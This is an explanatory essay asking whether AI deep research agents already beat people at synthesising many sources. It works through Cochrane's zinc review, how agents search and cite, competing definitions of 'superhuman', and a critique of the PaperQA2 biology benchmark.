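# Whether AI systems already exceed people at synthesising many sources, and how to measure it

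## What multi-source synthesis is and how AI systems do it

Multi-source synthesis means finding, selecting, reading and combining many sources into one answer or report. Doctors do it when they write a treatment guideline from forty drug trials, and bank analysts do it when they turn company filings into a memo. Until recently only trained people could do it, and a large job took them months. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now do a version of it in minutes when connected to a search engine. A deep research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads many pages or papers and writes a cited report with little human input. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer such agents, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific work.

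Some researchers call the ability superhuman, but that word has a definite meaning only if they specify which people they are comparing the system with and how they measure performance. Synthesis has several parts, and a system could do better than people at one part but not the others.

### Five stages, and a question about colds

Medicine has the most explicit procedure for synthesis, the systematic review, which answers a question by finding and appraising all the relevant research under a fixed protocol. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes the best-known reviews, and doctors widely treat them as the standard of evidence. Each review starts from a narrow question, such as whether antibiotics ease a sore throat (Cochrane, *Our evidence*). The training slides in Cochrane's *Searching for studies* (2022) list ten steps. Leaving out the initial planning and final updating, these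 can be grouped into five stages: finding sources, screening them, extracting their contents, weighing conflicting evidence, and concluding.

In Cochrane's *Zinc for the prevention and treatment of the common cold* (2024), ten reviewers answered the small question of whether zinc shortens a cold.

The reviewers searched six databases and two clinical trial registers, followed up reference lists and citations, and wrote to the researchers who ran known studies. Cochrane asks for a search this thorough because a limited one may find an unrepresentative set of studies.

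In screening, the reviewers kept only randomised trials that compared zinc with a placebo, and excluded any that combined zinc with other minerals, vitamins or herbs. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to judge each study independently, which guards against mistakes and one person's biases. Thirty-four trials with 8,526 participants remained, 19 on treatment and 15 on prevention.

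Extraction meant recording the form of zinc, the dose, how many days the colds lasted and the side effects for every trial. Even for one form, zinc gluconate, daily doses ranged from 45 to 276 milligrams.

The reviewers then weighed the evidence. Their main estimate combined eight treatment trials with 972 participants, and the results varied widely. On average, zinc shortened colds by 2.37 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 4.21 days. (Colds in the placebo groups lasted about a week, according to Cochrane's *Inconclusive evidence suggests zinc may slightly shorten common cold*.) The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between trials goes beyond chance, was 97%. The reviewers rated the certainty of the estimate as low on GRADE, a scale whose four levels are high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary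 of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, name five things to consider when choosing a level: risk of bias in the trials, inconsistency between them, indirectness (trials of a somewhat different question), imprecision, and publication bias (the tendency for unwelcome results to go unpublished).

The reviewers concluded that zinc may do little or nothing to prevent a cold, and that it may shorten one that has already started but increase minor side effects such as stomach upset.

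Five months later, Hemilä and Chalker, in *Shortcomings in the Cochrane review on zinc for the common cold* (2024), re-estimated the treatment effect from nearly the same trials. They dropped the nasal products because they saw no sense in averaging a trial of 190 milligrams a day with one of 0.046 milligrams. They restored a trial that the Cochrane team had left out of this calculation but used elsewhere in the review, and they separated adults from children. They also measured the effect as a percentage, because a cold that lasts one day can't be shortened by 2.37 days. In their analysis, lozenges shortened adults' colds by 37%, with an interval from 27% to 46%, and they called the evidence very strong.

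Hemilä had published earlier analyses in favour of zinc lozenges and is not neutral. Still, the two estimates are close, since 2.37 days is about a third of a week. The teams disagree about how far to trust the number, and a better search would not settle that because both already had the same trials.

A medical review typically takes people 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, and the slowest part is screening, in which two or three researchers may go through tens of thousands of titles and abstracts.

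### Breadth, depth and memory

Breadth is how much of the relevant material a report covers. In the zinc case, that means obtaining all 34 trials, including the ones from Iran and Burkina Faso. Depth is how closely the report examines a single point, such as noticing that one nasal spray in the pooled trials delivered about a four-thousandth of a lozenge's dose.

Some questions are almost purely broad. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of listing every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which takes dozens of independent lookups. A deep question in *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asks for the architect of the house where the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* lived for decades. The searcher has to identify the author, then the house,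 then the architect.

Researchers use the labels "deep search" and "deep research" inconsistently. In *WIDESEEK-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reserve "deep research" for intensively pursuing one complex query. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses "deep search" for finding scattered facts and "deep research" for turning a large amount of web evidence into a report, where the main difficulty is reconciling the sources. This second usage of "deep research" is the one that fits multi-source synthesis.

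A language model can also answer from memory, because it learns many facts in training. It may well repeat Cochrane's conclusion about zinc without consulting any sources. Such an answer can be correct but involve no synthesis, which makes it harder to test synthesis with questions whose answers are already public.

### Inside a deep research agent

At its simplest, a deep research agent is a language model in a loop with three permitted actions: search, fetch and stop. That is the formal version in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis*. A search returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and a fetch returns the content of a page. The fetched pages collect in an evidence pool $\mathcal{D}$. When the model stops, it writes the report

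$$r = f_{\theta}(q, \mathcal{D}),$$

where $q$ is the question and $f_{\theta}$ the model with its trained parameters. A trial that never entered the pool can reach the report only through the model's memory.

Commercial systems build on this loop. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent first makes a plan and splits the question into parts. For zinc, these might be lozenges, nasal sprays, prevention and side effects. The lead agent stores the plan outside its context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can use at once. In the 2025 system, anything beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) would have been dropped. Anthropic's instructions call for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Early versions without such rules sometimes launched 50 subagents for a simple query.

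Each subagent is a model with its own assignment and context window. By default, subagents tend to write long, specific queries that return few results, so Anthropic prompts them to start with short, broad queries and narrow down later. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs agents not to rely on a single search, and to look for gaps after each one and search again.

The subagents read in parallel and send back condensed findings. Their separate context windows also keep the material apart. When a single agent works through many subtasks in turn, leftovers from the earlier ones fill its window and its performance drops, a problem Xu and colleagues call "context pollution".

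Retrieved material needs sorting. Some systems, such as the literature agent PaperQA2, have a model score each passage for relevance before writing starts. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), an aggregator agent merges duplicates, reconciles or flags conflicts and discards weak evidence. Xie and colleagues have their agent keep notes under three headings: trusted claims, which it has checked against a source; untrusted claims, which other sources contradict; and uncertain claims, which have only partial support and are each listed with a page to visit or a query to run again.

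AI systems need a rule for resolving conflicting findings. In *Explore Before Committing* (2026), an agent that has followed several lines of search must favour the one with more direct evidence, more reliable sources and fewer unsupported assumptions. If the evidence is still insufficient, it must search again. This rule is a much looser counterpart to GRADE, since the agent has only a one-sentence instruction where a Cochrane team has a published tool for assessing risk of bias.

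The system then drafts the report with citations. The agent in *Dr.Credit* (2026) must cite every non-trivial factual claim, and may cite only pages it has successfully opened, not entries in the search results. In Anthropic's system, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents after the research ends and attaches sources to claims. This agent adds citations to sentences that are already written, so the match between each sentence and its source needs a separate check.

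Most revision happens before the report is finished. The lead agent reviews the findings and, if something is missing, changes its strategy or sends out more subagents. It stops when it judges the evidence sufficient. The agents in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* also stop when they reach a limit on computing. A Cochrane team has less discretion, since its protocol fixes in advance which databases to search and which studies qualify.

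### Where the speed comes from

Most of the time saved is in finding and screening sources and extracting data from them. A model reads a page in seconds, and many copies can read different sources in parallel, because whether one trial used a placebo does not depend on what another trial found. Anthropic's lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each subagent makes three or more tool calls at once. Running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries.

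Weighing and concluding are harder to divide than searching and reading, since one agent eventually has to consider all the results together. Anthropic's lead agent also had to wait for the slowest subagent in each batch before continuing. If a job takes a single agent 100 minutes, 90 of them for searching and reading, ten subagents sharing that work equally would reduce the total to 19 minutes, and a hundred would reduce it to just under 11. Beyond that, adding more subagents increases coverage but saves almost no time.

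Multi-agent systems need much more computation than a chat, using about 15 times as many tokens by Anthropic's count. Their scale has grown considerably since then. In one software project, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents over eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Fable 5.2 is one of the models at the frontier in December 2026. Anthropic released it on 9 November, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 overtook Carbon that month on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A general ranking is only a rough guide to how well a model synthesises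 sources, and many of the best-known comparisons with people used older models, from 2024 and 2025.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a database holds 1,000 records, 100 of them relevant to a question. A system returns 120 records, 90 relevant and 30 irrelevant.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of the relevant records that the system returned | 90 / 100 | 90% |
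| Precision | Share of the returned records that are relevant | 90 / 120 | 75% |
| Specificity | Share of the irrelevant records that the system left out | 870 / 900 | 96.7% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) | 81.8% |

Specificity depends on the size of the database. If the database had held 10,000 records, the same list of 120 would have had a specificity of 99.7%, with just as many irrelevant records in it. The term also causes confusion because some reviewers use it to mean precision, as JBI, another evidence-synthesis organisation, does in its manual.

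F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A system that returned all 1,000 records would have 100% recall but only 10% precision, giving an F1 of 18%. F1 weights the two equally, but reviewers usually care more about recall. Cochrane tells searchers to aim for high sensitivity (recall) and accept some loss of precision. A reviewer can quickly discard an irrelevant abstract but cannot assess a trial that the search missed. Even 90% recall may be too low if the ten missing studies differ systematically from the rest.

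Precision and recall can be calculated in the same way for statements. Precision is the share of a report's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims it should have made that it actually made.

There is often no complete list of what a report should contain, so graders score the text against a rubric, a list of criteria usually written by experts. A language model that does the grading is called an LLM judge. Anthropic's judge scored each output from 0 to 1 on criteria such as factual accuracy, completeness and source quality. To compare any of these scores with people's, a tester needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same task, with stated time, tools and pay.

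## Whether speed and breadth count as superhuman

Few people dispute that deep research agents read much faster than humans. People disagree about whether that speed makes an agent superhuman at synthesis, partly because they compare it with different humans under different conditions.

### Better than whom, and in how much time

Ethan Mollick, writing in *Superhuman?* on One Useful Thing when GPT-4 was the leading model, counted AI as superhuman at a task if it did better than most people, or even most experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a stricter standard in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call AI superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. They reserve "superintelligent" for a system that no group of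 people could compete with in any practically important domain.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a still higher standard in *From AGI to ASI*. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only 2010 technology, so they can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

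These standards differ greatly in difficulty. Most adults have never searched a clinical trial register, so a system that beats the median person at Cochrane's zinc question has achieved very little. An experienced reviewer is hard to beat, and the ten reviewers working together are harder to beat.

GPT-4's ranking on the American bar exam depends heavily on the comparison group. OpenAI put the model at the 90th percentile of test takers. A later analysis, which Mollick cites, put it at the 69th percentile of everyone who sat the exam and the 48th percentile of those who passed.

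The comparison depends just as much on how much time each side gets. If an agent and a Cochrane team each get ten minutes, the team will still be choosing search terms when the agent finishes its report. If each gets its usual time, minutes for the agent and about a year for the team, the agent has to match the quality of the team's work while finishing much sooner. With no time limit, the agent can run repeatedly, but its speed helps only if the extra runs improve the answer. A claim of superhuman synthesis could rest on any of these arrangements, and a win under the first wouldn't imply a win under the others.

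### Levels measured in percentiles

The best-known scale for comparing AI with people comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people can. The scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. (They also call generality "breadth", which is a different thing from the breadth of a report.)

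| Level | Minimum performance | Examples limited to a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
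| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, so a system that writes systematic reviews should be compared with trained reviewers.

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging overall. So a system could be Level 5 at finding papers and much lower at everything else. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have criticised the scale for treating generality as all or nothing and propose five levels of generality instead.

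The scale is useful for synthesis because it requires testers to name a population. But it sets no time limit, and even its top level compares a system with individuals, whereas people usually produce large reviews in teams.

### Bostrom's three forms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways of exceeding human intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

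A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster. In the zinc case, it would be like a single reviewer who finishes the whole review in a morning, with the usual care.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better, and it is strongest on tasks that divide into parts. A lead agent with its subagents has this structure. But Bostrom also requires the group to vastly outperform every existing mind or organisation across many general domains, and fifty subagents looking up board members fall far short of that.

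A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). It can do things that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Given the same 34 zinc trials, for example, it might work out why their results varied so much, which neither the Cochrane team nor its critics could do.

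Bostrom thought that each form could eventually create the other two, so they could all accomplish the same things in the long run, but they differ a good deal in the time it takes to produce one report. The reading-group guide gives the example of finding a single fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. A group would help much more with collecting results from hundreds of trials.

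Bostrom's first form, speed superintelligence, also requires more than fast reading. An agent that searches and reads a thousand times faster than a reviewer but weighs conflicting trials worse can't yet do everything the reviewer does, so it isn't a speed superintelligence, even though it is superhumanly fast at some stages of synthesis.

### The case for yes

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the boldest case in *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), an essay that Asia Times republished. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

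1. Computers had far better memory and speed than people long before today's AI.
2. Language models can now handle language, patterns and concepts roughly as well as people.
3. A system with both sets of abilities can do mental tasks that no person can. In a few minutes it can read an entire scientific literature and extract many of its basic conclusions.
4. A system can be superintelligent even if people are still better at some things.
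5. Therefore AI is already superintelligent.

Smith defends the fourth premise by comparing people with animals. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and Smith's pet rabbit can distinguish sounds that Smith can't, but nobody concludes that humans aren't truly intelligent. This shows that a few weaknesses are compatible with superintelligence, but not that every weakness is. It would be odd to call a system superintelligent if it read everything and regularly drew the wrong conclusion.

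The essay reports that, over a few months, AI tools helped move about 100 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's more than a thousand conjectures into the "solved" column of a list that Terence Tao started. This is direct evidence about synthesis, because most of the help was a form of literature search, and in many cases the models combined theorems that were already in print. Tao's explanation is that AI can go through a thousand problems and solve the easiest, which human mathematicians would never bother to do. The models' breadth produced results that no individual had produced, and they did not need to reason more deeply than a mathematician.

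The second premise is the weak point when the argument is applied to synthesis. Smith puts AI's scientific reasoning at the level of "a fairly smart human" and suspects that it may never get much better than people at judgement. But a medical review requires more than a fairly smart human. If the system weighs evidence less well than a trained reviewer, then the job it does in minutes is a different and easier one, and the words "many" and "basic" in Smith's third premise allow for this. A physicist who commented on the essay at Noahpinion, Smith's blog, found that GPT-5.2 did some things in minutes that would take a PhD student days, but also made bone-headed assumptions no human would make. Another reader objected to the word "superintelligent", because people don't normally use it for a system that is well below human level at many common-sense tasks.

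In a 2026 comment for *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego make the more modest claim that current language models already have general intelligence, by which they mean strong performance across many domains. They think critics often reject this because they confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. No person knows everything or avoids all mistakes, so it would be unfair to demand either from a machine.

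The comment sets out three tiers of evidence, as Erika Johnson describes in UC San Diego's account of it. The lowest tier is adequate conversation. The expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The comment concludes that the leading models met the first two. It came out months before the AI proofs of autumn 2026, which give models a much better claim to the third tier in mathematics.

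Chen and colleagues also treat speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence, not as part of it. Smith's argument, by contrast, needs speed to count. On Chen and colleagues' view, an agent that reads a literature in minutes does not count as more intelligent because of its speed. They also give little weight to invented facts, since people have false memories too. That is a fair point about whether a model is intelligent, but an invented trial in a report is still a problem for the doctor using it.

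### Calculators, shallow work and large teams

Calculators have been faster than people for decades, and search engines cover more pages than any librarian could. If that doesn't make them superhuman minds, it isn't obvious why reading quickly should make an AI system one. A commenter at Noahpinion called AI a "very impressive calculator" and asked why a scientist with a truly superintelligent assistant would still need to spend months on a project.

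*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that machines and animals already perform at superhuman levels in narrow domains, such as calculators in arithmetic, computers in chess and bats in sonar. The word "superhuman" therefore means little when it applies to a single task. Smith replies to this objection that a language model combines the speed computers already had with a wide range of abilities they used to lack. That breadth makes a real difference to synthesis, because a search engine leaves nearly all of that work to its user, while a deep research agent does not.

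Speed counts as superiority only once the work is good enough to use. A calculator is accurate as well as fast, and nobody would call it superhuman at arithmetic if it got one sum in ten wrong.

In *The shallowness of Deep Research*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes asking OpenAI's first Deep Research agent, in early 2025, to collect data on antibody responses to one variant of the COVID virus after vaccination. He wanted raw measurements from all available studies in machine-readable files, with each person's age and any earlier infection where the studies reported them. The agent returned a thin table that missed the hundreds of measurements in a dataset Kucharski's own team had published the year before, which would have been an obvious place to start. Kucharski compared the agent to a lazy and ultimately unsuccessful PhD applicant. It also wrote a long summary, which he found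 acceptable as an overview of a few papers but not as rigorous research.

This was one request to an agent that is now nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence about the systems of December 2026. The principle behind it has dated less. If an analysis needs a complete dataset, a partial one that arrives in ten minutes doesn't beat a complete one that takes a month. How complete the data must be depends on the job. Kucharski would consider using the same tool to check whether he had overlooked something, and even a patchy list can be useful for that, because a single useful addition justifies the few minutes spent.

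An agent's defenders can also argue that speed improves quality, since a fast system has time to repeat its search and check its work. This helps with errors that vary from one run to the next, but if the agent never opens the supplementary files where researchers keep their data, it will miss the same measurements on every run.

Kucharski also argued that research groups train PhD students so that they improve, and that a permanent beginner who always needs close guidance would be much less useful than non-scientists imagine. Models have improved greatly since then, but a group that corrects its agent today can't count on the correction lasting until next month, as it would with a student.

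The remaining objection is that a team with enough time can read a whole literature, even though no individual can do so in ten minutes. Suppose a search turns up 10,000 abstracts and a person needs one minute for each. One reader would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Twenty readers would take a little over eight hours. Finishing in ten minutes would take 1,000 readers with ten abstracts each, and somebody would then have to combine their decisions. Cochrane's rule that two people judge every study would double the workload.

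People can in principle match an agent's breadth, and Cochrane teams routinely do so on narrow questions. But such teams are rare and expensive, and for most questions the realistic alternative to an agent's report is one person working for an afternoon, or no report at all. This is a good argument that agents are useful, but it shows only that they cover more sources than an individual can in the same time, not that they surpass a team that has a year.

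Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable as their technology improves, so any threshold based on human performance keeps moving. For example, a review team in 2026 may well use AI to screen abstracts. Unless the test specifies which tools the experts may use, it can end up comparing AI alone with experts using AI.

### Connecting distant fields

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection in a 2023 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He asked why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause related symptoms and that one of them points to a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) repeats the question along with an old quip in reply, that the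 models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked for them, though the blogger was less sure of this by 2025.

A report that lists findings from ten fields has breadth, but synthesising those findings requires working out what they imply together. If models hold all the relevant findings but never do this, their breadth is more like that of a library, which stores knowledge without combining it.

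The standard example of such a connection comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. His *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986) examined two sets of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One set was about Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten in the cold and cut off circulation. These papers linked the disease to thick blood, clumping platelets and vessels that constrict too readily. The other set was about fish oil, which seemed to thin the blood, reduce clumping and relax the vessels.

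Swanson put the findings side by side and proposed that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's. He reasoned that if A changes B, and B plays a part in C, then A may affect C. Swanson called the result "undiscovered public knowledge" because every piece of it was already in print but no one had drawn the conclusion. Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). In their double-blind trial, fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's tolerate cold, but not patients whose symptoms came from another disease.

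Each step in Swanson's argument was easy once both literatures were considered together. A language model always has both available, so on the face of it the example strengthens Patel's objection. It also suggests why discoveries might be slow to appear. A thousand substances and a thousand diseases make a million pairs, and many of them will share some intermediate B by coincidence. Producing candidates is easy, but somebody then has to choose the promising ones and run trials, each of which takes years.

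Mathematics doesn't have this bottleneck, because mathematicians or a computer program can check a proof once it is written. In 2026, OpenAI's AI found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's proposed limit on how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel acknowledged that this was the kind of connection he had asked Amodei about and that he was now "totally moving the goalpost". Sanderson gave another example, an AI's solution to an Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The AI had brought in Markov chains, a tool from probability theory, and mathematicians who heard the basic idea could immediately see how to continue.

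Sanderson calls such results "lightning bolts" between fields and contrasts them with building a new "mountain", or body of theory. Mathematicians had to build two mountains, elliptic curves and modular forms, before anyone could connect them to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The next goal Patel proposed was to build new theory of this kind, by inventing concepts that unify fields or create new ones.

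Within months, one result seemed to show more than speed. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the large class known as NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

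Patel's objection in its original form has therefore failed, because models can connect distant ideas and turn the connection into a discovery. But this may not carry over to synthesis, for two reasons. First, mathematics gives a model unusually clear feedback, whereas the 1986 fish oil hypothesis would have had to wait for its trial no matter who proposed it. Second, a mathematician can overlook fifty relevant papers and still prove a theorem, but a reviewer who overlooks fifty relevant trials may reach the wrong conclusion. So the Unique Games proof is strong evidence of reasoning ability but only weak evidence that a model will find every zinc trial and report its dose correctly.

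It is still unclear why the connections took so long. Sanderson suggests that a model which writes by predicting what comes next tends to stay within the field it started in, because a leap to another field is an unlikely continuation. Patel puts more weight on training problems that reward such leaps. Sanderson also sees a role for groups of agents. He describes how the number theorist Hugh Montgomery showed a formula about the Riemann zeta function to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from work on the energy levels of atomic nuclei. That conversation happened by chance, but a developer could arrange thousands like it between specialised agents.

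### Strange intelligence and the trouble with one ranking

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Since there are countless goals and environments, they argue that there are countless ways to be more or less intelligent, rather than a single scale of intelligence. Human strengths and weaknesses follow a familiar pattern, but AI has what they call "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways people don't expect, sometimes within the same domain. For example, a model could prove a famous conjecture and also make foolish assumptions.

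Their account limits what we can infer from a single result. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has made an error no person would make. The error reveals a blind spot, but doesn't by itself show how capable the system is elsewhere, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans lack general intelligence. Successes call for the same caution. People who score high on an IQ test may have other abilities too, but a machine with a high score won't necessarily have them. Similarly, a system that searches the literature well may not be good at assessing the papers it finds, even though trained reviewers often have both skills.

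Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any overall ranking of AI against people is arbitrary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes such a ranking, a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Calculating such a score requires dividing thinking into tasks and weighting each one, and a different but equally sensible set of weights could give a very different score.

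The same thing can happen within synthesis. In an invented example, an agent's report scores 95 for coverage and 60 for weighing evidence, while a human reviewer's report scores 70 and 85. With the same two reports, the agent wins by 84.5 to 74.5 if coverage makes up 70% of the total, but the reviewer wins by 80.5 to 70.5 if it makes up 30%.

This argument is strongest against general rankings of intelligence, where no one can say what the weights should be. For a particular job, there is often a reason to prefer some weights over others. A researcher who wants to know which zinc trials exist should care mostly about coverage and might rightly choose the agent. A panel deciding whether to recommend zinc to patients needs good coverage but also needs to know how far to trust the result, so it might rightly choose the reviewer.

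## Search questions with checkable answers, tried by people and by AI

The simplest way to compare an agent with people is to give both the same questions, each with one correct answer, and count how many they get right. The phrase "superhuman synthesis" comes from a study that relied largely on this method. In that study, from September 2024, FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, tested its literature agent PaperQA2 against trained biologists. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, concluded that the agent matched or beat experts at answering questions from papers, summarising research on a topic, and finding contradictions between papers.

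### PaperQA2 and the nine biologists

PaperQA2 is a language model (GPT-4-Turbo in most of the study) with four tools. The first turns a question into keywords and fetches about a dozen papers. The second splits the papers into passages, ranks them by similarity to the question, and has a model summarise the top 30 and score each for relevance out of ten. The third finds works that cite, or are cited by, any paper with a passage that scored eight or more, much as Cochrane's reviewers follow up reference lists. The fourth writes an answer from the best 5 to 15 summaries. The model has instructions to reply that it cannot answer if the summaries don't contain enough information.

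The agent can search again if it finds too little. When FutureHouse made it follow a fixed sequence of steps instead, its accuracy dropped significantly. The agent used an average of 14.5 papers per question, at a cost of $1 to $3.

To test the agent, FutureHouse wrote LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about biology. Experts based the questions on obscure findings in papers less than three years old. Each answer had to appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally in no other paper. Every question included an option for insufficient information to answer.

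The human baseline came from nine people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related science. Each received two 20-question quizzes, with up to a week for each. They could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions. FutureHouse asked them not to use AI but had no way to enforce this. It paid them $3 to $12 per question, depending on how well they did, which came to $50 to $100 an hour. They gave 266 answers, so most questions had a single human answer.

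In this test, precision is the share of answered questions that a person or system got right, and accuracy is the share of all questions they got right. PaperQA2 had a precision of 85.2% and the biologists averaged 73.8%, a statistically significant difference. PaperQA2's accuracy was 66.0% and the biologists' was 67.7%, which is not a significant difference.

A simple formula connects the two measures:

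$$\text{accuracy} = \text{precision} \times \text{share of questions answered}$$

PaperQA2 declined 21.9% of the questions, so it answered 78.1%. Multiplying 0.852 by 0.781 gives 66.5%, close to the 66.0% it averaged over three runs. The same formula implies that the biologists answered about 92%. The table converts these figures into results per 100 questions and includes the original version of the agent, PaperQA.

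| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PaperQA | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| Nine biologists, average | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 got about as many questions right as the biologists and half as many wrong, which is an advantage for a scientist who plans to rely on its answers.

### What the word "superhuman" rests on

Declining questions raises precision only if the person or system tends to decline the ones they would have got wrong. If the biologists had skipped another 14 questions in every 100 at random, their precision would have stayed at 74% and their accuracy would have fallen to about 58%. If they had instead skipped 14 of the 24 they got wrong, their precision would have risen to 87%, above PaperQA2's, and their accuracy would not have changed.

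PaperQA2 may have been better than the biologists at recognising those questions, or it may just have been less willing to guess. The study can't separate these explanations because the two sides had different incentives. FutureHouse paid the biologists a bonus for each correct answer and deducted nothing for a wrong one, so guessing would rarely cost them money. The agent's prompt told it not to answer without enough evidence. The biologists might have been much more precise if wrong answers had been penalised.

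Precision is also a poor standard on its own. The original PaperQA had a precision of 76.5%, slightly above the biologists' average, but it answered barely half as many questions correctly. A system could get an even higher precision by answering only the ten questions it was most likely to get right.

FutureHouse wrote the last 101 questions after it had done most of the engineering, to check that it hadn't fitted the agent to the first 147. Accuracy stayed about as high on the new questions, but precision was about ten points lower, at 82% or 83%, with each of the three language models FutureHouse compared. That is still above the biologists' average, by eight or nine points instead of eleven.

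The biologists' precision also varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. If their scores followed a normal curve, about one in nine would have matched the agent. The agent's result would then not count as superhuman on the scale Morris and colleagues proposed, where superhuman (Level 5) means better than everyone.

The word "synthesis" is harder to defend than "superhuman". Skarlinski and colleagues themselves note that a LitQA2 question often needs only one passage from one paper. Finding that passage among millions of papers and understanding it is difficult, but the agent rarely has to combine findings. FutureHouse's announcement, *PaperQA2* (Rodriques, 2024), used the more fitting phrase "scientific literature search". It also claimed that the agent had higher accuracy than PhD-level biologists, when it actually had higher precision.

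In a third round of quizzes, some people scored above 90% on questions where the earlier average had been 66.3%. FutureHouse discovered that websites had copied some of the first 147 questions from its public files, so a Google search led straight to the answers. It threw out the affected results. PaperQA2 doesn't search Google, so the leak had helped only the people. Most of today's agents do search the open web, so a similar leak could help them too.

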